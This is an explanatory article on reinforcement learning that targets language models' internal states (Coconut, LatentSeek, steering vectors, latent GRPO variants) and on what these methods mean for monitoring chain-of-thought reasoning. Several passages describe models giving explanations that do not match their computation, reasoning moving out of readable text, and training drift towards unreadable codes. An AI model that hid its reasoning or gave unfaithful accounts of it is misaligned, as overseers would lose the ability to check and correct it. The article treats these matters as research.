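# Reinforcement learning on a language model's internal states: what it improves and what it means for oversight

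## What it means to optimise a model's internal states

Reinforcement learning on a language model's internal states is a family of methods that use a score, called the reward, to shape the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. A language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kind of attempt more likely. In most current systems, an attempt is written reasoning followed by an answer. The newer methods act on the numbers the model computes to produce that writing, or do without written reasoning altogether, which matters to anyone who checks a model by reading its reasoning.

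### One sum inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. In "36+59=", for example, attention lets the vector at the equals sign take in both 36 and 59. Both parts add their result to the vector they received, so the vector accumulates changes from layer to layer. The vector at one position and one layer is a hidden state. The model's weights are the numbers inside the layers that determine what they add. Training sets the weights, and they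 stay the same from one problem to the next.

After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It draws one token from these, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Later positions can still use earlier hidden states through attention, but only the chosen token goes back into the first layer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. One path through the layers estimated the total at about 92. Another worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the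 tens, which did not match the trace. The tracing works on an approximate copy of the model, and it gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Chain of thought and outcome rewards

A language model can add two two-digit numbers in one pass through its layers. Longer problems often don't fit into one pass, because the fixed number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. Suppose Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. To find her total time, a model can write 10×3=30, then 5×8=40, then 30+40=70, using earlier results in later passes. This written reasoning before the answer is called a chain of thought. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small and now very old model,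 on grade-school word problems. It solved 42.9% of them with a chain of thought and 16.5% when it had to answer immediately.

A model can learn to write such chains by imitating worked solutions. Reinforcement learning needs only problems and a way to check the answers. An outcome reward depends only on the final output. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a response earns 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, using a template for the layout but no constraint on the reasoning itself. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English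 with Chinese, so the developers added further training stages.

A correct final answer doesn't show which of the several hundred words in an attempt helped produce it. Policy gradient methods handle this crudely, by sampling complete attempts and adjusting the weights to make the choices in each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward. Guo and colleagues used a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem.

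Say a model tries Carmen's problem eight times and gets it right twice, for an average reward of 0.25. GRPO subtracts that average from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the two correct attempts score about +1.7 each and the six wrong ones about −0.6. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's score, whether it is part of the decisive multiplication or a filler word. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Two further terms limit the size of each update and keep the model close to a reference version. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), groups tend to be large because an attempt's score is meaningful only in comparison with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question.

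### What overseers can read

Carmen's intermediate results feed into what the model computes next, which makes them useful both to the model and to an overseer, who may be a developer, an outside tester or a second model that screens the first. The story about carrying the 1 came after the answer and played no part in producing it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model may be unable to solve hard problems without it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) adopts the view from earlier work that monitoring is possible mainly because the model has to put its reasoning into text once a task is difficult enough. Monitorability means how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning or internal states.

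Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations wrote a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle calls monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* names changes to the training rewards and a move to reasoning in hidden states as sources of this fragility.

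Even an ordinary chain of thought gives an overseer real but unevenly reliable evidence of a model's computation. In examples from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude wrote out steps for the square root of 0.64 that matched its internal computation. For the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

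### Two ways to reason without writing

Latent reasoning is reasoning carried by hidden states instead of written text. Hao and colleagues motivate it by arguing that a model spends nearly the same computation on each word in a reasoning chain, even though most words are there for fluency and only a few require difficult planning. A hidden state can also hold more than the single word drawn from it. Their method, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), was the starting point for much of the work on latent reasoning.

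In Coconut, a special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. The model computes its last hidden state as usual, but instead of using it to pick a word, it feeds the state directly into its first layer as the next input. A hidden state used this way is called a continuous thought. After a fixed number of these steps, a second marker switches the model back to writing.

The training used written solutions and no rewards. GPT-2 first learned to write complete solutions. The researchers then replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts (two per step in the arithmetic experiments), then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. At each stage, they trained the model to predict the remaining text. The resulting model scored 34.1% on the same grade-school problems, about twice the score of the model that answered immediately but well below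 that of the model that wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers skipped the gradual replacement, accuracy fell to 14.4%, so in this experiment, at least, the model did not learn useful continuous thoughts from questions and answers alone.

Carmen's puzzle comes from *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026), a later study of such models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave the puzzle to a GPT-2 trained with Coconut and checked which tokens lay closest to each successive vector. The top matches included 30, then 40, then 70. The model wrote only the final 70, so someone without access to its hidden states would not have seen the intermediate results. Critics of this design often call it neuralese. The forum post *What is neuralese?* uses the word for any reasoning loop that passes along numbers instead of language.

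The other route still generates text one token at a time but makes each pass through the model longer. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that sends its hidden states through the same 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of 44 layers while storing the weights of 22. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. News reports say OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses looping, but this has not been officially confirmed. Raschka points out that a looped model can still write a chain of thought, and that the loops only add computation before each token. An overseer can still read the text, but it may reflect less of the reasoning because more of the work can happen between tokens.

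### Three meanings of "optimising internal states"

Any reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights also changes its hidden states, because the model then computes different vectors from the same text. In that loose sense, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's internal states were optimised too. Researchers usually use "optimising internal states" more narrowly, for three procedures that have little in common from an overseer's point of view.

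One procedure adjusts the vectors for a single problem without changing the model's weights. *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called LatentSeek. The model first writes an ordinary chain of thought and grades its own solution. LatentSeek keeps the last-layer hidden states behind the opening part of that chain (the first fifth, for instance), and a policy gradient step shifts them in the direction that should raise the grade. The model turns the shifted vectors into words, continues writing from there and grades the new solution, usually for no more than a few rounds. The model still writes text between the altered vectors and the answer, but Li and colleagues found that it often reached correct answers through passages that made no sense to human readers. The reward is also weaker than the one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because a new problem has no answer key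 and the standard version relies on the model's own grade instead.

A steering vector is a more durable change. The model adds the same vector to its hidden states at a given layer, whatever the problem. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) start the vector at zero, let the model attempt mathematics problems, and use the rewards to adjust only the vector, keeping the original weights frozen. The effect lasts until the vector is removed, which restores the original model exactly. The model still writes out its reasoning before it answers. An earlier study, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), found that vectors of this kind matched the accuracy of full training on two mathematics benchmarks, and in several cases exceeded it. The vector is a convenient place to look for what the reward taught the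 model, because the whole change is a few thousand numbers per layer, whereas full training alters billions.

The most far-reaching procedure trains the model's weights by rewarding answers that it reaches through latent steps. For example, a Coconut model could be trained this way instead of on worked solutions. It would generate continuous thoughts and write an answer, and training would reinforce whatever produced a correct one. The change lasts until someone retrains the model or restores an older copy, and it affects every later problem, including kinds that were not in its training. If the model reasons only in continuous thoughts, it writes no text between the changed states and the answer. A looped model trained the same way may still write out reasoning before its answer.

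Policy gradient training makes sampled choices more likely, but Coconut computes each continuous thought from the previous one without sampling. Training therefore has to add randomness somewhere or send the training signal back through the vectors directly. Optimising continuous thoughts also calls for caution, because developers can't read them to check for drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning drifted into mixed languages under an outcome reward, and its developers noticed because they could read it.

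### What the evidence has to settle

Whether any of these procedures improves a model's outputs depends a good deal on what it is compared with. Coconut did better than a model that answered immediately but worse than one that wrote out its reasoning. A fair test also has to separate the effect of the changed states from the effect of any extra training or computation that came with them.

A higher score does not show what the learned change does, because an outcome reward checks only the answer. To check how the model reached that answer, researchers have to translate the vectors back into words, as with Carmen's 30, 40 and 70, or alter them and see whether the answer changes as it should.

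*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways that monitoring a chain of thought can fail. The chain may lack the information an observer needs to predict the model's behaviour, it may contain that information in a form that is hard to understand, or it may state everything clearly and the monitor may still draw the wrong conclusion. Continuous thoughts could cause the first failure because they take steps out of the text, and LatentSeek's unintelligible passages look like the second. Steering vectors keep the reasoning in writing, so their effect on oversight is harder to predict. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also notes that recent frontier models can do more without any chain of thought, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. Overseers may therefore lose some of their ability to monitor models even if no developer ever applies a reward to a hidden state.

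## Theory: how a reward reaches an internal state

A reward is a single number that arrives after the model has finished answering. To change an internal state, which is a vector, training must turn that number into a direction to move it. For written reasoning, the method for doing this dates from the early 1990s and relies on the model drawing each word at random, with known probabilities. A continuous thought involves no random draw, and much of the theory of latent training deals with the missing randomness.

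### From a reward to a hidden state

Suppose a model produces a text y with probability p(y), and a grader gives the text a reward R(y). Training tries to raise the average reward over everything the model might write:

J = Σ p(y) R(y)

The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the change in the weights that raises J fastest. Changing the weights changes p(y) but not the grader, so ∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y). Nobody can add this up over all possible texts. But ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y), which turns the sum into an average over texts that the model itself produces:

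∇J = average of R(y) ∇log p(y)

So it is enough to sample some texts, find the change in the weights that would make each one more likely, and multiply that change by the text's reward, R. The grader can be anything that returns a number. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so every word in the text gets the same credit. GRPO uses the same method but replaces R with the text's score relative to its group.

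The same reasoning works for a single hidden state. To turn its last-layer hidden state z into word probabilities, the model scores each word by multiplying z with that word's output vector w, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. In LatentSeek, the method that adjusts vectors for one problem at a time, Li and colleagues treat z itself as the thing to change. The gradient for z is R ∇log p(word | z), where

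∇log p(word | z) = w(word) − the average output vector, weighted by the current probabilities

Take a vocabulary of three words with output vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,0), and let z be (0,0). All three scores are zero, so each word has probability 1/3, and the average output vector is (0, 1/3). Suppose the model draws the second word and the answer earns a reward of 1. The gradient is (0,1) − (0, 1/3) = (0, 2/3). A step of size 1.5 moves z to (0,1). The second word now scores 1 and the others still score 0, so its probability rises from 0.33 to 0.58.

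A reward of 0 would have left z unchanged, and a reward of −1 would have moved it to (0,−1), lowering the second word's probability to 0.16. LatentSeek's rewards run from −1 to 0, so the method mostly pushes vectors away from words that led to a low reward. It also always picks the highest-scoring word instead of drawing one at random, so the averaging argument above holds only approximately.

Each hidden state also affects later words, but LatentSeek's update for a hidden state counts only the probability of that state's own word. Li and colleagues chose this simplification because, they argue, the search would otherwise concentrate on the first hidden state, since everything after it depends on it.

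Ordinary training uses the chain rule to pass a signal like (0, 2/3) back through the layers to the weights that produced z. When developers train a steering vector, the signal changes only that vector. In all these cases, the reward affects the hidden states through the probability of a word.

### Why a continuous thought has no probability

Generating attempts takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the model being trained differs from the one that generated the attempts. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio of a word's new probability to its old one. In the example, the ratio is 0.58/0.33, or about 1.8.

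Training also uses the ratio to limit how much a word's probability changes. A common setting removes the incentive to push the probability further once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Another limit is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, measured in nats. The step in the example produces a divergence of about 0.12 nats.

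Coconut computes each continuous thought directly from what came before. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* that all the probability is then on a single vector. Any change in the weights moves that vector, so the updated model has no chance of producing the old one, and the ratio of new to old probability has no useful meaning.

The lack of randomness interferes with training even before the first update. Jung (2026), in *Dropout-GRPO*, notes that repeated attempts at a problem pass through identical continuous thoughts. If the model also picks its answer words with little randomness, all the attempts end in the same answer. GRPO trains the model by comparing attempts within a group, so the model learns nothing when the answers are identical.

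Because each thought is a smooth function of the one before, training could instead send derivatives back through the whole chain. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) say in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* that this is possible in principle but takes a lot of memory, and that such demands limited Coconut to six continuous thoughts.

### Ways to supply the missing probability

Butt and colleagues add noise. They work with soft tokens, which are averages of the vectors a model looks up for words (their embeddings), weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives "ten" a probability of 0.7 and "five" 0.3, the soft token is 0.7 times the first embedding plus 0.3 times the second. They then add Gaussian noise of size σ to every coordinate. If h is the vector before the noise and h′ the vector after it, then

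log p(h′) = −‖h′ − h‖² / 2σ² + a constant

where ‖h′ − h‖ is the distance between the two. A high reward pulls h towards the noisy vector that the model happened to use. The noise is about a third as large as a typical embedding.

This approach assumes that a random nudge in any direction gives the model a sensible alternative thought. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025) object that the noisy vector may not correspond to any mixture of words. They add that a vocabulary has far more words than a vector has coordinates, so nobody can trace a helpful nudge to a particular word's probability. The gradient for the noisy model is still correct on average, so their objection is more about how efficiently the model learns than about whether the gradient is correct.

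Zheng and colleagues instead add noise to the words' log-probabilities, before the averaging. They draw the noise from the Gumbel distribution because adding it independently to each log-probability and choosing the word with the highest result selects each word with exactly its original probability. They then weight the words by their noisy scores rather than choosing only the highest, so the input remains a mixture of real words. They treat the noisy scores as the model's random choice and use the probability of those scores in the ratio. This assumes that the probability of the scores can stand in for the probability of the vector they produce.

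*Latent-GRPO* (2026) argues that the Gumbel formula can change probabilities in the wrong direction. After a successful attempt, the formula raises the probability of words that received positive noise and lowers the probability of words that received negative noise. The noise is negative in about 37% of draws. *Latent-GRPO* therefore shifts all the noise above zero, but acknowledges that the resulting formula is no longer an exact probability. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because an attempt that succeeds while a word has less weight than usual is some evidence for giving that word less weight, and the original formula averages out to the correct gradient over many attempts. With only a few attempts per question, though, many of the changes are due to chance.

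Another problem in *Latent-GRPO* is averaging across different correct solutions. One correct solution to Carmen's puzzle starts with the crosswords and another with the sudokus. A model that reasons in writing has to sample one or the other, but training that pulls a single continuous thought towards both may settle on a vector in between, from which the model can continue neither. The risk is greatest at the first step, where all attempts share the same prompt. *Latent-GRPO* therefore updates the first step of only one correct attempt, the one with the highest average log-probability.

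Jung takes the randomness from dropout, an older technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. Each attempt uses one selection for all its continuous thoughts and again during the update. Different attempts therefore run on slightly different versions of the model and can reach different answers. The chance of drawing a particular selection doesn't depend on the weights, so it cancels out of the ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the answer's words. The update propagates derivatives from those probabilities back through the continuous thoughts.

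Jung proves that, with K attempts per question, the average update points in the right direction and is (1 − 1/K) times the correct size, or seven eighths for eight attempts. The proof applies at the start of each round of updates and requires leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It concerns the average reward over all possible selections, so it does not cover the slightly different model that results from later switching dropout off.

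*Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses dropout, but gives each continuous thought its own probability. During training, the method computes the thought four times with different units switched off and measures the mean and spread of the results. It then calculates the thought's probability as if it had been drawn from a Gaussian with that mean and spread, which is the surrogate policy. When the outcome is good, training moves the mean towards the thought that the model used.

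Under dropout, the real distribution of thoughts need not resemble a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. You et al. prove that the error in the update is small if the gradients of the surrogate and real log-probabilities are close, but they do not establish how close those gradients are in an actual model. They also have to set a minimum spread, because otherwise training could raise the surrogate log-probability without limit by shrinking the spread around a thought the model had already used.

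Yang and colleagues do not assign a probability to continuous thoughts. Their model generates both ordinary text and continuous thoughts, and it selects when to emit the markers that, as in Coconut, switch latent mode on and off. The weights and the preceding text fully determine each thought, so the probability of an attempt depends only on its text positions, including the markers, and the ratio is well defined at each of them. This method needs no noise on the vectors, but it assumes that sampling the text creates enough variety between attempts.

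The reward also has a weaker influence on the latent states. The abstract describes gradients that pass through the latent computation, but to save memory, the implementation computes the latent steps without tracking derivatives. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the latent states get their form mainly from earlier training on written solutions. The reward still affects the latent states indirectly, because the same weights produce both them and the text.

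### Why the number of coordinates matters

Even when a continuous thought has a probability, the ratio behaves differently for vectors than for words. *LaST-R1* (2026), a method for training robots that reason in latent vectors, uses a Gaussian with the same noise σ in every coordinate. If an update shifts the mean by δ in each of D coordinates, the KL divergence is

Dδ² / 2σ²

If a state has 4,096 coordinates with noise of 0.1, and each mean shifts by 0.01, the divergence is 4,096 × 0.0001 / 0.02, or about 20 nats. Each coordinate contributes only 0.005 nats, since its mean has moved by a tenth of the noise. But the shifts combine into a distance of 0.64, more than six times the noise in that direction. By comparison, the divergence was 0.12 nats in the three-word example, where a word's probability rose from 0.33 to 0.58.

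For a vector sampled from the old model, the median ratio after this shift is about one in 800 million. GRPO's usual range is 0.8 to 1.2, so that step would contribute almost nothing to further updates, whatever the reward. To keep the ratio mostly within the range, each mean could move by only about 0.0003. Adding noise also helps. Raising σ to 1.0 reduces the divergence to 0.2 nats, but the noise may then obscure the information in the vector. Real updates don't shift every coordinate equally, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

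*HyLaR* (2026), which mixes words and latent vectors in one sequence, describes the same sensitivity and adds that errors build up because each latent vector feeds into the next step. Ratios at latent positions can also differ greatly in size from ratios at text positions, even though the same rule limits both. *HyLaR* therefore places its latent vectors on a sphere instead of using an ordinary Gaussian. You and colleagues drop both constraints, so their objective has no term that limits how far a latent state can move.

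### How much a vector can carry

The large number of coordinates makes these updates difficult, but it also lets a continuous thought hold far more information than a word. A choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 words carries at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits, and less whenever the next word is predictable. A vector of 4,096 coordinates, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Noise lowers this limit. If the noise is a third as large as the signal in every coordinate, the standard formula for a noisy channel gives at most about 6,800 bits.

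These figures overstate the practical difference. A model that writes words can still use its past computation by attending to earlier hidden states, as well as through the words it chose. A continuous thought computed without noise also contains nothing the model couldn't recompute from the question. It helps because a result from the last layer can re-enter the first layer almost intact, and another full pass can build on it. This lengthens the chain of computation that nobody can read, which a later section discusses as opaque serial depth.

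A vector can also hold far more information than an outcome reward provides. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per attempt. Training can find a useful way to fill the vector, but the reward specifies very little of its contents.

### Several search paths in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a continuous thought can use some of this capacity. Their problem involves a network of points joined by one-way links. The model receives the list of links, a starting point and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which can be reached from the starting point. Each point has its own token.

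Zhu and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer in which each continuous thought represents every point reached so far in a graph. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. The model starts with the vector for A. After one step, the thought is (A + B + C)/√3, and after two steps it is (A + B + C + D + E)/√5. In general, the thought after c steps is the sum of the vectors for all points within c links of the start, scaled to length 1. They call this a superposition.

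The first layer copies the start and end of each link onto the marker that follows it in the input. In the second layer, the continuous thought attends to links that start at a point it already contains, and adds their end points to itself. An MLP then removes weak stray signals and gives the remaining points equal weight. To answer, the model compares the thought with the two candidates. In the example, the second thought has a match of about 0.45 with D and zero with an unreachable point.

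The theorem is that this construction always gives the right answer if the number of continuous thoughts exceeds the network's diameter, which is the most links needed to get from any point to another point reachable from it. For a model with a fixed number of layers that reasons in writing, the best known method needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better written method could need as few steps as continuous thoughts do.

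The proof assumes that the vectors for all tokens are at right angles to one another, which requires at least as many coordinates as tokens. A 100,000-word vocabulary would need at least 100,000 coordinates, but real models have a few thousand, so their vectors can only be almost at right angles. The proof also sets a maximum input length. Most importantly, Zhu and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the proof does not show that training will find them. *Latent-GRPO* treats blending several paths as a hazard, but blending works here because every part of the network is set up to process the blend.

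Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on small problems of this type, using worked solutions instead of rewards. It solved nearly all of them, whereas a 12-layer model that wrote out its reasoning solved 83%. The two-layer model's continuous thoughts lay closer to reachable points than to unreachable ones, as the theory predicts. At the first step, its attention to links from reachable points averaged 2.12, against 0.04 for other links. By the fourth step, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while links on the correct route still received 2.23. Attention was now concentrated on one path, so the search was less even than the one in the proof.

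*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation of why training produces this behaviour. In a simplified two-layer model, the strength of the local search stays bounded during training, which keeps the model from settling on one path too early. But *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) finds superposition only in models trained from scratch with Coconut. It collapsed in models that had first learned from ordinary text, as practical systems do. A blend of tokens also need not represent competing lines of reasoning. A mixture of "(" and "{", for example, only reflects uncertainty about punctuation. *The Illusion of Superposition?* suggests that continuous thoughts may instead be useful because they can express intermediate results for which no word exists.

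More general theory favours vectors only for some problems. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that latent reasoning is more efficient on problems with many parts that a model can work on at once. Written reasoning has a proven advantage on certain problems of approximate counting and sampling, because it can make random choices, unlike a deterministic latent process. Drawing each word at random from a probability distribution is therefore useful for some kinds of reasoning as well as for training.

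### What the reward leaves out

None of these derivations contains a term for whether a person can read the latent state. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer and sometimes its format. Butt and colleagues give 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. A few rewards depend on more than the answer. In LatentSeek, for example, the model grades its whole written solution.

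A model could rotate each continuous thought before passing it on and reverse the rotation when the thought comes back in. It would give the same answers as the original model and earn the same rewards. But someone who looked for the nearest word to each vector, the method that recovered Carmen's 30, 40 and 70, would find nonsense. Because both models earn the same rewards, an outcome reward alone doesn't push training towards the unreadable version, but it also doesn't stop training from drifting that way for some other reason.

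The same argument applies to written reasoning. A model that consistently swapped "ten" and "five" in its chain of thought, and swapped them back when using them, would lose no outcome reward. Even so, most written reasoning remains readable after training, partly because the model learned from human text to use words roughly as people do before it received any reward. Many training methods also add a KL penalty for diverging from a fixed copy of that earlier model. If the copy would write a word once in 10,000 times at some point in the text, a model that always writes it there has a divergence of about 9 nats at that point. The penalty therefore discourages a private code, although developers often give it a small weight.

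Reasoning in words also limits what code a model could develop, because each step has to be one of a fixed set of symbols with established uses. This offers less protection than it may seem to. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages, and LatentSeek, which has no penalty for straying from ordinary text, produced unintelligible passages. One of its solutions contained the phrase "down step two andLet" and still reached the correct answer. The readability of written reasoning therefore depends heavily on the human text the model starts from and on how far training lets it move away from that text. Even readable text can be an inaccurate description of the computation behind it, and an outcome reward corrects neither problem.

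Latent methods have some of these protections. Coconut starts from human-readable solutions, and soft tokens are mixtures of real words. But the restraints on later drift are often weaker. Jung's penalty applies to the words of the answer and not to the continuous thoughts before it. You et al. use no penalty. Yang et al. compare the model with its own most recent version instead of a fixed original, which limits how far it moves in each step but not how far it drifts over many steps. Their reward also includes a bonus for correct answers that used latent mode, and one variant adds a bonus for keeping the visible text short. Both bonuses encourage the model to move reasoning out of the text.

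## Experiments that adjust internal states one problem at a time

The simplest way to apply a reward to hidden states doesn't train the language model. A program adjusts the hidden states for one problem, obtains an answer and discards the adjusted states. The idea predates reasoning models. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues gave GPT-2 a small additional model that scored its text on, for example, how positive it was. Before each new word, they shifted GPT-2's stored hidden states in the direction that raised the score. For RE-Control (2024), Kong, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a hidden state how highly a reward model would rate the finished answer, then adjusted the hidden states to raise the predicted rating.

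Both methods use the chain rule to compute the gradient of the score with respect to the vectors directly. LatentSeek grades finished text, so it needs a policy gradient instead. It was designed to produce correct mathematics, whereas the earlier methods were designed to adjust tone, topic or helpfulness. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) groups it with methods that optimise latent states and usually leave the weights fixed.

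### How LatentSeek searches

In LatentSeek, the model grades its own written solution using four prompts. It is asked to check whether the final answer is correct, whether the solution addresses the problem as stated, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the solution ends with a definite answer. The last two checks count double. The total score runs from −1 if every check fails to 0 if every check passes, so a solution that fails only the arithmetic check scores about −0.33. The model is not asked to check whether a person could follow the wording.

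If the grade is too low, LatentSeek adjusts the vectors that produce the opening of the solution, usually the first 10% or 20%, and the model writes and grades a new solution from the adjusted vectors. The search allows up to ten updates, but the average on the two larger benchmarks was below two because the models gave many of their first attempts a high enough grade.

Li and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales updates, so the first update is about as large for a grade of −0.3 as for −1. With so few updates per problem, the grade mainly determines when the search stops.

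### How much of the gain comes from the search

Li and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, four from Alibaba's Qwen series and one, Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta. All date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's leading systems. The benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 grade-school math word problems), MATH-500 (500 harder problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American competition). They used two prompts, one asking for the final answer in a box and the other for the response in JSON, a structured format that programs can read.

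With the boxed format, average accuracy rose from 73.4% to 83.3% on GSM8K, from 60.8% to 64.6% on MATH-500 and from 4% to 10% on AIME 2024 (from 6 to 15 correct answers out of 150). The table shows the GSM8K results by model. In "best of three", the model writes three solutions and keeps the one it grades highest, which takes slightly more computation than LatentSeek.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Boxed: chain of thought | Boxed: best of three | Boxed: LatentSeek | JSON: chain of thought | JSON: best of three | JSON: LatentSeek |
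|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 68.0 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 65.2 | 61.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68.1 | 68.3 | 70.9 | 15.3 | 6.1 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 66.4 | 74.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.0 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 72.9 | 78.5 | 69.1 | 76.0 | 83.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B account for nine tenths of the gain with the boxed format. The strongest model, Qwen2.5 14B, gained less than half a point. It averaged only 0.05 updates per problem, so the search hardly ran.

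LatentSeek beats best of three on GSM8K by an average of 2.8 points with the boxed format and 15.2 points with JSON. Li and colleagues highlight the larger figure, much of which comes from the smallest model. That model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, solved 68% of the problems with the boxed format but 15% of the same problems with JSON, so many of its JSON failures were probably due more to formatting than to mathematics. LatentSeek raised its JSON score to 44%, but used a learning rate at least 200 times higher than for the other models and made the responses almost four times as long. With JSON, LatentSeek also beat best of ten, which uses at least five times as much computation, by 10.5 points, or 3.9 points without the smallest model.

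Formatting may also explain part of the gain with boxed answers. On GSM8K, Li and colleagues added a reward for correct formatting for three of the five models, and those three gained the most. Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, later ran LatentSeek on two of the same models and got broadly similar results on GSM8K and MATH-500, except for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with boxed answers. There they measured 53.2%, far below the 78.5% that Li and colleagues reported and close to the 50.2% they found without search. The formatting reward could account for the gap if the rerun left it out. On ASDiv-Aug, another set of word problems, the same model scored 46% with LatentSeek and boxed answers but 91% with JSON, so formatting can make a difference of that size.

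Two control experiments suggest that the grades help. Adding random noise to the vectors once, with no grading, left accuracy slightly below that of ordinary chain of thought. In the other, Li and colleagues ran the search with every grade fixed at −1. Average GSM8K accuracy with JSON was 63.0%, compared with 61.6% for no search and 77.2% for real grades. But a search with a fixed grade of −1 never stops early, even after it finds a good solution, so this control can't show whether real grades help by guiding the search or by stopping it at the right time.

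A variant with a perfect verifier shows how much stopping matters. The verifier assigns −1 to every wrong answer and 0 to a correct one, so until the model finds the correct answer, its updates follow the same rule as in the fixed-grade control. Across the three benchmarks and both formats, this variant scored about 19 points higher than ordinary chain of thought. However, the verifier uses the answer key, which isn't available for new problems, and the model gets repeated attempts until it is right. The same applies to the paper's most striking comparison, in which Qwen2.5 1.5B solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%. The small model had up to 256 updates, and the answer key determined when it stopped.

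In practice, the search depends on a grader that makes mistakes. The models' grades of their own answers agreed with the answer key 83% of the time on average. Replacing self-grading with a published reward model for mathematics lowered accuracy on GSM8K with JSON from 77.2% to 64.8%.

### Correct answers after unreadable text

One GSM8K problem asks how far each of two trains travels over two days. The original chain of thought gave 197.5 miles. After LatentSeek's updates, the solution began "Let find this, let'll more understand it" and ended with the correct answer, 230. A solution to another problem began "First solve the total downloads of downloads" and later computed 60 + 180 + 126 = 366, which was also correct. In other solutions, the first three tokens included strings such as "thecy" and "theella". Li and colleagues conclude that the best reasoning path for a language model need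 not resemble human reasoning.

The examples don't fully support that conclusion. LatentSeek updates each vector separately, so nothing makes neighbouring words fit together, and garbled openings are an expected side effect. In the downloads problem, the sum that produces the answer comes later, in text the model writes in the usual way. The garbled words may have helped only by giving the model a different starting point. Li and colleagues say that correct answers often followed unintelligible reasoning, but they support this with examples and word clouds and give no count.

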